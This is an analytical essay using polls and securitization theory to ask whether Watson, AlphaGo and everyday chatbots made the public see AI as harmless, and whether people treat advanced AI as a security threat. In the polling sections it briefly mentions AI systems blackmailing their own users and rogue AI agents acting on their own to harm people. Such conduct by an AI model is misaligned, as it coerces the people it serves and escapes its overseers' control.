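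Even some customers misunderstood Watson. A senior doctor at a Florida hospital that used it described it to patients as a "worldwide consultation". In an unpublished study at a Danish hospital, Watson agreed with local doctors only about 33% of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Agreement elsewhere reached 96% for some cancers, but this shows only that Watson could reproduce what doctors already did. IBM told STAT that the product was improving quickly and saving doctors time, and many doctors in India and Southeast Asia said the same.

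IBM's Watson health business did not last. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, spent $62 million over four years on a separate Watson project before giving it up. IBM created its Watson Health division in 2015 and spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical data, but it had shelved Watson for Oncology by mid-2021. In January 2022, Francisco Partners (2022), an investment firm, announced that it would buy Watson Health's data and analytics assets. According to SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022), the division reportedly had revenues of about $1 billion a year but made no profit. IBM kept the Watson name for more modest software, such as an assistant that answers customers' routine questions.

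By then, the public had seen Watson presented both as a friendly machine about to cure cancer and as an example of hype. Either image could make people relaxed about AI, but only the first fits the claim about products. People who remember Watson Health's failure may be calm because they think AI doesn't work very well.

### How IBM spoke about danger

People often asked IBM's scientists and executives about machines turning on humans, and the answers were consistently reassuring. When asked in 2011 whether Watson was HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Ferrucci told Markoff that his model was the helpful computer on *Star Trek*. John Kelly, a senior vice president, complained in CRA's *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing* that Hollywood and the media had given people the wrong idea of AI. He preferred to call IBM's systems "cognitive", and wrote that they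 involved neither sentience nor autonomy.

In 2016, Campbell told Eadicicco that the concern about AI raised by Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk was "definitely" overblown. He thought AI safety research was worthwhile, but that the problem wouldn't really matter for decades. In the meantime, he saw a bigger danger in failing to use AI, because people would miss its benefits in health care, education and driving. IBM was selling AI for some of those purposes, so it had an obvious interest in reassuring people. Campbell may well have been sincere, though, and many researchers outside IBM held similar views.

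Robert Picciano, another IBM executive, described the audience differently. In *Are People Afraid Of IBM's Watson?* (2015), CRN, a magazine for technology sellers, reported him as saying that many viewers had been afraid. He said the contest had inspired people, but that they also loved to bring up the Terminator and Skynet, the computer system behind it. This is one executive's recollection four years later, without any figures, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate fear of a product he was selling. Kelly and Picciano both thought the public was too frightened of AI, while Barrat thought it was not frightened enough, though all three were describing roughly the same years.

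### Did Watson make people complacent?

To isolate Watson's effect on people's views of AI, researchers would need to compare those views just before and after the Jeopardy! contest, or compare viewers with similar people who did not watch. None of the polls and press studies described here made either comparison, so they show only what happened to attitudes while Watson was famous.

The press was mostly favourable to AI, but worries about it were growing. Fast and Horvitz extracted more than 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots from The New York Times between 1986 and 2016. They paid three people to rate each paragraph as optimistic or pessimistic and to mark particular hopes and fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Kelley and colleagues cite another study that found no support for the idea that news coverage of AI is negative.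 The favourable coverage included a 2013 article on how Watson's technology had moved on from *Jeopardy!* to helping doctors make diagnoses.

The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. There were only 231 mentions in 30 years, and some were false positives, because Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if just one of the three raters had marked it. Their software found a similar trend in posts on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015. The keywords most associated with AI in those years included "driverless vehicles" and "doomsday". The general growth in coverage of AI began in late 2009, over a year before Watson played, so Watson did not start it.

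Monmouth University Polling Institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) offers a comparison over almost the same period. It asked 1,005 Americans whether AI would do society more good or more harm, repeating a question from 1987:

| Expected effect of AI on society | 1987 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% |
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% |
| Equal amounts of both | 29% | 43% |

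The share of Americans who expected AI to do more good than harm fell by almost half in the 28 years between the two polls, a period that included both Deep Blue and Watson. Other events could also have affected opinion, and people might have become even gloomier without the two machines. But we would not expect this drop if famous game-playing machines had left a lasting impression that AI was benign.

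The 2015 poll also found that 44% of respondents were very or somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race. Monmouth University Polling Institute found no substantial difference in worry between people who had heard a lot about recent progress in AI and those who had heard less. This suggests that news of Watson and similar machines did not calm people, although by 2015 the news about AI also included Hawking's warnings. Thinking machines were expected to improve people's quality of life by 49% of those who had heard a lot, compared with 25% of those who had heard nothing. Those who had heard a lot were also better educated on average, which may explain some of that gap.

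After six years of Watson in the news, Americans were divided on whether AI was safe. In a spring 2017 poll reported in Morning Consult's *What Americans Are Most Worried About When It Comes to Robots*, 41% thought it was generally safe and 38% thought it unsafe. If Watson did calm people, the effect was too weak to make most of them think AI was harmless.

### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. It had improved through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which moves lead to a win. Many experts had thought such a victory was at least a decade away. Campbell called it a big milestone but also the end of an era, because Go was the last traditional board game that computers had not mastered. He expected researchers to move on to messier problems. On this view AlphaGo, like Deep Blue,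 was impressive but safe, because it only played a board game.

Many writers on Chinese policy say that AlphaGo had a very different effect in China. On 20 July 2017, China's cabinet published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes the Lee Sedol match as China's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 frightened the United States into a huge research effort. In this account, China learned from AlphaGo that AI would be critical to military and economic superiority, and that it was behind.

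Much of the evidence comes from two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI and spoke to The New York Times in July 2017. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* reproduces the report, in which the professors describe AlphaGo's defeat of the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 as a "sort of Sputnik moment" that opened the way to new funding. Quartz pointed out that the Times had not named the professors, and summarised them as saying that the Go defeats had "played a role". CNAS (2017), a US think tank, relied on the same two advisers but used stronger wording than Quartz, saying that the games "galvanized the country's politicians".

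People disagree about which match was the turning point. The venture investor Kai-Fu Lee says it was the Ke Jie match. But Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016) reports that experts who were to draft a national AI strategy for 2030 met on 1 September 2016. Ke Jie lost more than eight months later, so his defeat cannot have started the planning, though it may have brought in more money. South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* acknowledges that the plan may have come two months after that match by coincidence. The Lee Sedol match came before the September meeting and could have prompted it, unless officials had already begun work before the match.

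There is firmer evidence that the Lee Sedol match made the Chinese public curious. Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher on Chinese AI policy, says in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019) that the match was televised across China, and that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the country's main search engine, jumped afterwards. The searches do not show whether people were also alarmed.

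Ding saw a similar jump in searches later in 2016, when the Obama administration published three reports on AI. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, says the reports received more attention in China than in the United States, and that Chinese readers took them as a sign that a major American strategy was coming. She also says Go might interest military planners because its strategy and tactics resemble those of warfare, so a machine that masters it suggests that AI could help commanders make decisions. AlphaGo was probably one of several things that pushed China towards its plan, and the American reports may have mattered as much.

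Even the strongest version of the AlphaGo story gives only limited support to people who want the public to fear advanced AI. AlphaGo supposedly made Chinese officials fear that another country would have better AI than China, and they responded by building more AI. China's plan covered farming, medicine and manufacturing, but it also called for AI in guided missiles, surveillance cameras and internet censorship.

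## Whether using AI products makes AI seem harmless

Americans who use AI products are more relaxed about AI than Americans who don't, which fits the second step of the claim. The clearest evidence comes from Gallup's *AI*, a report on a 2025 survey that asked US adults to choose between two statements. 49% chose the one that described AI as "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives, and 49% chose the one that described it as very different from earlier technologies and a threat to humans and society.

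Among daily users of generative AI, 71% chose the calmer statement, compared with 35% of people who never used it. Gallup found smaller gaps between users and non-users of more familiar products. The gap was 27 percentage points for virtual assistants and about 20 points for both smart devices, such as robot vacuum cleaners, and personalised content, such as film recommendations.

The largest gap is, perhaps surprisingly, for chatbots, the most capable of these products, possibly because many people don't realise that products such as film recommendations use AI. The 36-point gap for generative AI is also between daily users and people who never use it, while the other gaps are between all users and non-users, which probably makes them smaller.

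The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020) reports the same pattern before ChatGPT, in a March 2020 survey of 1,900 US adults. Almost half used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa. Of those users, 63% supported developing AI and 46% supported public funding for AI research, compared with 51% and 37% of non-users. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, said that assistants might be "helping to pave the way for broader acceptance of AI". This is much the same effect Barrat complained of, although people can support developing a technology without thinking it harmless.

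Britain has a similar gap. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* reports that 26% of people who use AI every week see it as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users.

### Do products calm people, or do calm people use products?

Gallup suggested that "as usage expands, acceptance may follow". That would be true if using AI makes people more relaxed about it. But people who are already relaxed may be more willing to use AI, in which case the gap in attitudes between users and non-users isn't evidence that using it changes people's views.

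People's attitudes affect how much they use AI. In Gallup's survey, 64% said they would resist using it in their own lives for as long as possible. The Tony Blair Institute found that the most common obstacle to using AI was a lack of trust in its output, which 38% of respondents mentioned. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 UK adults in which 42% said they deliberately limited their use, mostly because of worries about privacy and security. If worried people avoid AI products, the remaining users will seem less worried even if using the products hasn't reassured them.

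The Delaware survey gives a reason not to read too much into such gaps. Among people who often watched science fiction, 67% wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it. This 12-point gap is the same as the one between users and non-users of voice assistants. If that gap meant voice assistants had won people over to AI, the science fiction gap would mean that films about dangerous computers had too. Barrat might accept that, since he thought such films had inoculated people against real concern. A simpler explanation is that people who like technology tend to both watch science fiction and use voice assistants.

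Gallup's figures let us estimate the most that wider use of AI could reassure the public. Suppose every American became a daily user of generative AI. If use caused the whole difference between daily users and other Americans, the share choosing the calmer statement would rise from 49% to 71%, the current share among daily users. If use caused half the difference, the share would be 60%, and if it caused none, the share would stay at 49%. Even at 71%, more than a quarter of Americans would not choose the calmer statement. These estimates also assume that using AI never makes people more worried. If it does, the share could fall below 49%.

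The same survey offers weak evidence that the true effect is well below the maximum. Of adults under 30, 43% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 19% of seniors. If use caused the whole 36-point gap, this 24-point difference in use should have made young adults calmer than seniors by up to about nine points (24% of 36). But Gallup found that opinions did not differ much by age. Young people may have had other reasons to worry that cancelled out the effect, such as having to look for a first job.

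Questioning the same people before and after they started using a chatbot would provide better evidence, as would giving chatbots to a random half of a group of non-users, but none of these surveys did either.

### More use and more worry in 2026

Worry about AI rose in the United States as chatbots spread. It should have fallen if using AI products made people think AI was harmless and nothing else changed. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults in a May 2026 Elon University survey had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The share who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

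Using chatbots may still calm people. Even if use caused the whole 36-point gap in the 2025 survey, a 13-point rise in the share of people using chatbots would calm only about another 5% of the population, and a year of bad news could easily outweigh that. Opinion had also moved the other way earlier. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while chatbot use was also spreading. Any effect of use has therefore been too weak to determine which way public opinion moves.

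Young adults are especially awkward for the claim. They were the heaviest users of generative AI in 2025, but they have since soured on AI faster than any other age group:

| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 36% | 47% |
| Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 30% | 20% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | 62% | 75% |

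As recently as 2024, only 27% of this age group thought AI did more harm than good. Gallup cites other research showing that young adults had become more negative about AI despite adopting it. But these figures cover the whole age group, so the young people who turned against AI could be the ones who use it least.

Many of the UK adults who worry about AI must also use it. In December 2025, the polling company YouGov found that 75% of UK adults were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, while 37% said they never used AI. Even if everyone who never used it was concerned, the other 38 points would have to come from the remaining 63% of adults, so at least six in ten of them were concerned. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter of the 34% who used AI frequently were concerned. The real figure is probably much higher, since this minimum assumes that every other adult was concerned.

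Verian's *Despite widespread concerns, nearly seven in ten Britons use AI* (2026) gives similar results for a milder worry. In the same month, 69% of adults used AI tools and 75% were concerned about people using AI irresponsibly, so at least 44% used AI tools and had this concern.

AI use in Britain has kept growing. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons now use AI every week, and their concerns, especially about privacy and trust, do not appear to stop them. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* reports that 41% of people surveyed in April 2026 were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it, but more expected to use it in future (43%) than did not (26%). They may find it useful, or feel they have little choice. In the June survey by King's College London, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they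 wanted to.

Using a chatbot can also give people new reasons to worry. Rainie and Anderson found that 51% of users at least sometimes felt they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on the chatbot for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. Most also described good experiences, such as learning new things.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found something similar among users of its chatbot, Claude. The people whose work AI had sped up most were more concerned about losing jobs to it. They may worry that their employers have also noticed how quickly AI can do their work. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes hope and alarm as existing together within each person rather than dividing people into camps. One lawyer in Israel saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability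 to read them unaided.

These worries show that users do not generally see AI as harmless, but most are about jobs, privacy, trust and personal habits. Someone could have all of these worries and still think that an AI system could never escape human control. Only YouGov's question about a threat to humanity comes close to the danger Barrat had in mind.

### What everyday use does not show

A subtler version of the claim is that AI products mislead people about where AI is going rather than what it is now. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* made this argument in September 2026, the week an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. It said that most people find AI only modestly useful, "a more clever Google search", while many of the people who build it worry that it could destroy humanity.

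Axios illustrated the difference with two imaginary people. A mid-career manager has little time to experiment and uses AI mainly to search and to improve emails and presentations. The results range from delightful to unimpressive, and the manager doesn't understand the hype. A data scientist at Anthropic spends all day with AI that is rapidly improving. AI companies also work with new models weeks before releasing them, and see early training data on future models months in advance.

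The manager in this story could understand today's chatbots well and still misjudge the next ones. Once a chatbot writes good emails, a better model will write only slightly better ones, even if it is much better at mathematics or programming. People who use chatbots only for emails therefore see little of the progress.

Staff at AI companies have a very different experience. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

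Anthropic has also compared what its staff and the public expect. In August 2026 it surveyed 1,334 employees, while the polling company Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults. The surveys listed eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. According to Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the results, the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. They disagreed about the future, as Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report:

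| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of the respondent's current work | 5% (workers only) | over half |
| Average share of the respondent's working hours that AI could cover | 28% (workers only) | 75% |

These results support Axios' claim that the public expects much less progress than people at the frontier do, but they count against its claim that most people see AI as a cleverer Google search. If most people saw AI that way, they should have rated its present abilities well below the staff's ratings, but they did not. People also seem unlikely to expect a search engine to make a Nobel-level discovery within about four years. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the share of the public who expected such a discovery from AI had risen to 44%.

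The 39% is slightly high because it excludes people who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of respondents depending on the question. If we count them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the figure falls to between 31% and 34%. Employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. The public sample also came from an online panel that people choose to join, so it missed adults who don't use the internet.

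Park reports that the researchers attribute the two groups' different expectations to different experiences of AI. One reason is that the groups reasoned alike about its consequences. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the connection was about equally strong. Another reason is that the groups reported different time savings, which people can observe in their own work. Of US adults who used AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff.

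The problem with Gallup's users also applies to Anthropic's staff. People who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to take a job at an AI company, so some employees probably had high expectations before they saw anything unusual. They also have a financial interest in believing that their product will transform the economy. Some of the disagreement may reflect accurate views on both sides, because AI can save a programmer far more time than it saves a nurse. Early access to new models probably matters least, since a few weeks' head start can hardly explain such a large disagreement about 2030.

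Ordinary users might not become more afraid even if they could see everything that lab staff see. In September 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew Research Center, about the centre's surveys of the public and of AI experts. He summarised the difference between the two groups as "night and day", with the experts optimistic and the public apprehensive, partly because people think AI is fundamentally uncontrollable.

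## Whether the public treats advanced AI as a security threat

People can be apprehensive about AI without treating it as a security threat. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the best-known statement of securitization theory, which explains the difference. Societies deal with most dangers through ordinary politics. Road accidents kill many people, and governments respond with speed limits and safety budgets. A danger becomes a security matter when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as their country, and an audience accepts that it must come before other problems. The audience will then tolerate measures it would normally reject; the book's examples are secrecy, conscription, extra taxes and limits on basic rights.

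In securitization theory, an issue becomes a security threat only if the audience accepts it as one, whether or not the threat is real. Barrat made what Buzan and his co-authors call a "securitizing move" when he likened AI to ballistic missiles, but the move could succeed only if other people agreed. The government does not have to take exceptional measures for the move to succeed, as long as people would accept them.

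Buzan and his co-authors mainly studied speeches and political debates, so polls are only a rough way to apply their definition. But pollsters have asked about each part of it: whether people believe AI threatens survival, whether they put it before other problems, and which measures they would accept.

### Whether people believe the threat

When asked, most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 73% of US adults said they were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. When Monmouth University Polling Institute asked a similar question in 2015, only 44% were very or somewhat worried.

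In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser, who founded the statistics website Our World in Data, quotes the full question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" He takes the answers to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is probably right, but people can believe there is a risk without thinking it likely. The words "future", "could" and "potentially" all make it easier to express concern, and someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred might sensibly be very concerned, given what is at stake.

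Far fewer people think the worst outcome is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A question about "risk" gives a result much closer to Quinnipiac's, with about two-thirds of respondents warning of a moderate risk (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*).

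| Answer | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% of adults |
| Moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | The Express Tribune, September 2026 | About two-thirds |
| Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 38% of adults |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% of registered voters |

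Wording may not explain the whole difference between 73% and 27%. The Argument polled voters rather than all adults, and polled them in late May and early June, before a series of public warnings in September. But the same person can easily give both answers, because people may worry about something they do not expect to happen.

The 27% is arguably too strict a measure of belief in the threat. During the Cold War, people could accept that nuclear war threatened their survival without thinking it likely. The 38% who are very concerned may be a better estimate of how many Americans see AI in a similar way. That is still a minority, but too large a one to say that the public simply considers AI harmless.

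Views of AI risk also vary by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious in September, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The question covered every kind of risk, so respondents could have been thinking about jobs rather than security.

### Hostile governments, misuse and loss of control

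People who fear AI may fear a foreign government or criminals using it, or the AI itself. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (misuse), while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm (loss of control). Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion.

Barrat was mainly worried about loss of control, so the 33% came closest to his view. But respondents could pick only one answer, and many who picked misuse may have been worried about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September poll, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. News of rogue AI agents had set off a public debate just before the Quinnipiac poll, which may have made loss of control a more popular answer than usual.

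Pollsters sometimes blur the two fears. In September 2025, the Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be "used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave as examples developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and "blackmailing users". According to Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The weapons are an example of misuse. The blackmail could be misuse by a criminal or an AI system blackmailing its own user, so it is hard to know which danger the 63% had in mind. Demand Progress is also a campaign group, and the question gave people two alarming examples before they answered.

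Americans find attacks by foreign governments the easiest AI danger to believe in. In 2025, Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation that works on AI and US national security. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% of all respondents thought it very likely.

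Only 41% of the same sample said AI would make national security risks worse, while 37% said it would make them better. At least 46% of respondents must therefore have expected AI attacks without thinking AI would make the country less safe overall. Some may have assumed AI would also help with defence. More people thought AI would improve military threat detection and intelligence analysis than thought it would worsen them, though between 20% and 32% had no opinion on each of the military questions. Others may have imagined fairly minor attacks, since "attack" could cover anything from a stolen database to a war.

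People who expect such attacks may see the foreign government as the threat and AI as just one of its weapons. They would then want their own country to have better AI, and could still think that AI itself is perfectly controllable.

Many Americans are unsure how AI will affect US competition with China. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), 43% expected a negative effect over the next ten years and only 5% expected a positive one. Another 30% were not sure, the highest figure for any of the report's 13 subjects. A "negative effect on competition" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the United States falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous. Larger shares expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security (69%), children's safety online (61%), and jobs (58%).

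### Whether AI comes before other problems

The Argument's poll gives the clearest evidence of how much priority voters give AI, because the same voters answered questions about extinction and about the issues that mattered most to them. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

From these figures we can work out whether believing in the danger made people give it priority. Imagine 100 voters who answered in the same proportions as the sample. Of the 27 who thought extinction likely, 25 left AI out of their top two issues, so only two included it. Six of the 100 included AI, so the other four were among the 73 who did not say extinction was likely.

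| Out of 100 voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said extinction was likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Did not say so | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7% of people who expected AI to wipe out humanity (2 in 27) gave AI priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). That expectation seems to have made almost no difference to whether people treated AI as a leading issue.

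Because the published percentages are rounded, the 7% could have been anything from about 4% to 11%, and the 5% anything from about 3% to 7%. Believing extinction was likely might therefore have tripled the chance that a voter gave AI priority, or it might have lowered it. But whatever the exact figures were, about nine in ten of the people who thought extinction likely considered two other issues more important.

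Some respondents may have said "likely" without meaning it. If so, the share of sincere believers who gave AI priority was higher than the raw figures suggest, but probably still small. If half of the 27% were insincere and none of them put AI in their top two, then 13 or 14 of every 100 voters were sincere believers. Two of those put AI in their top two, which is still only about 15%.

The third step of the claim is therefore half right. In mid-2026, Americans did not prioritize AI as they would a security threat. The claim's explanation is that everyday products make AI look harmless, but that cannot be true of the quarter of voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone and still ranked other things higher. Convincing people who think AI is safe that it is dangerous might only move them into this group.

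The headline's conclusion that these voters "don't care" is too strong, because each voter could choose only two issues. The question, as Jain reports it, also gives no date for extinction, and someone who expects it in 100 years has good reason to base their vote on this year's rent.

Voters may also see no way to act on the issue at an election. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party could do a good job. A voter in the last group might be very afraid of AI and still have no reason to choose a candidate because of it.

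Jain and a fellow analyst, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, have another explanation. They think the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares AI to abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion rights, was already unpopular before the court did it in 2022, but earlier polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans. Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a leading issue.

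The poll offers some support for this explanation. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that Jain considers most exposed to AI already. Opinion on data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI, also fits. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to building new ones locally rose from 49% to 61% in about four months of 2026. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Local construction seems to have affected people in a way that AI in general did not. However, someone can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without being worried about advanced AI.

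Two people interviewed for the same Associated Press story, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), described personal concerns about AI, though neither is quoted as mentioning extinction. A truck driver in rural Minnesota worried mainly about jobs, including his own, and could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway all day and night. A science teacher in Utah was frustrated that the president opposed regulating AI companies.

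AI did not become voters' leading issue before the November 2026 midterm elections, even though data centres had become prominent in some major races. Pew Research Center found that the economy came first (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Gallup found that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in October (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). People rated 11 issues, and half of registered voters called the economy and health care extremely important, according to Gallup's release, carried by Targeted News Service. An AP-NORC survey also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

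The war in Iran ranked near the top of Gallup's list, which shows that voters will prioritize a security issue if it is already happening. The fighting was in the news every day, while the AI catastrophe that many of the same voters feared had not happened.

Senior congressional staff did not expect voters to care much about AI either. When Punchbowl News asked them in the spring to name the three issues that would matter most to voters, 6% named AI or data centres, 93% named inflation and the cost of living, and 23% named national security and foreign policy (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). Democratic and Republican staff were similarly unlikely to name AI, at 7% and 5%. Staff with this view would have had little electoral reason to spend time on AI legislation, whatever they thought of the danger.

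### Whether people would accept exceptional measures

Large majorities of Americans want the government to regulate AI, but this does not show that they see it as a security threat, because regulation is usually part of ordinary politics. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 91% of respondents thought it important to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who thought it very important. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and only 9% opposed it. Governments already impose safety standards on aircraft and medicines without declaring an emergency, so a person could support the same for AI while considering it no more dangerous than a new drug.

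Stopping development would be a better example of an exceptional measure, since it would prevent an entire industry from improving its main product. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what US companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The other 23% chose another option or had no opinion. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

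The 30% is close to the share who thought extinction likely in The Argument's poll, but the figures come from different samples taken months apart, and the published results don't show that the two groups were the same kind of people.

A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had found far more support for stopping. In its survey of 2,000 adults, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it was proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development (Future of Life Institute, 2025). These shares total well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both, although development cannot pause and continue slowly at the same time.

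That overlap probably explains much of the difference between the two polls. The Future of Life Institute let people support several policies, whereas the Quinnipiac University Poll made them choose the one closest to their view. If three-quarters of the 47% who chose slowing down would also have agreed to a pause, asking about a pause separately would have produced about 65%, almost exactly what the Future of Life Institute found. The lower figure is the better estimate of how many people want to stop, but the higher one better reflects how many would tolerate it, which is closer to what Buzan and his co-authors had in mind.

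Neither poll described what stopping would involve. A government might have to inspect computer chips, close data centres or punish researchers who continued in secret, and other countries might carry on. People might also have to wait longer for new medicines. Respondents who supported a pause probably had not considered all this.

Other results suggest that people want caution, which few would oppose, but don't show how far they would go to get it. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to managing the risks of AI, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries such as China. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered, and wanted the most powerful systems built only if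 people could control them and shut them down. The institute campaigns for such rules, but its results agree with Quinnipiac's.

Using AI does not seem to stop people from wanting regulation. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 63% said too little, compared with 71% of those who had not used it at all. This difference is in the direction that the claim about products predicts, but it is small.

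Americans are most willing to change their minds about an unusual measure when they think about foreign rivals. Vigers and Lall report that 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to consider other countries developing such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. The threat made the measure more acceptable, much as securitization theory predicts.

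The measure, however, was to build more dangerous AI. Unlike fear of losing control of AI, fear of another country's AI is a reason to speed up development rather than slow it down. If people blamed the threat on a foreign government, they could end up supporting the race that Barrat warned about. Something similar may have happened in China after AlphaGo.

### How the question changes the answer

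Polls can give very different impressions of how much the public prioritizes AI, depending on the question. In AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government. A few months earlier, The Argument had found that 6% put AI in their top two issues. AP-NORC's respondents could rate as many goals highly as they liked, and about as many rated protecting workers just as highly. The Argument's respondents had to choose between AI and other issues, so its result is the better measure of priority in the sense that securitization theory requires.

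Answers also depend on whether the pollster suggests the danger, as Quinnipiac does by mentioning human survival. With an open question, people have to think of AI themselves, and then of extinction rather than jobs or privacy.

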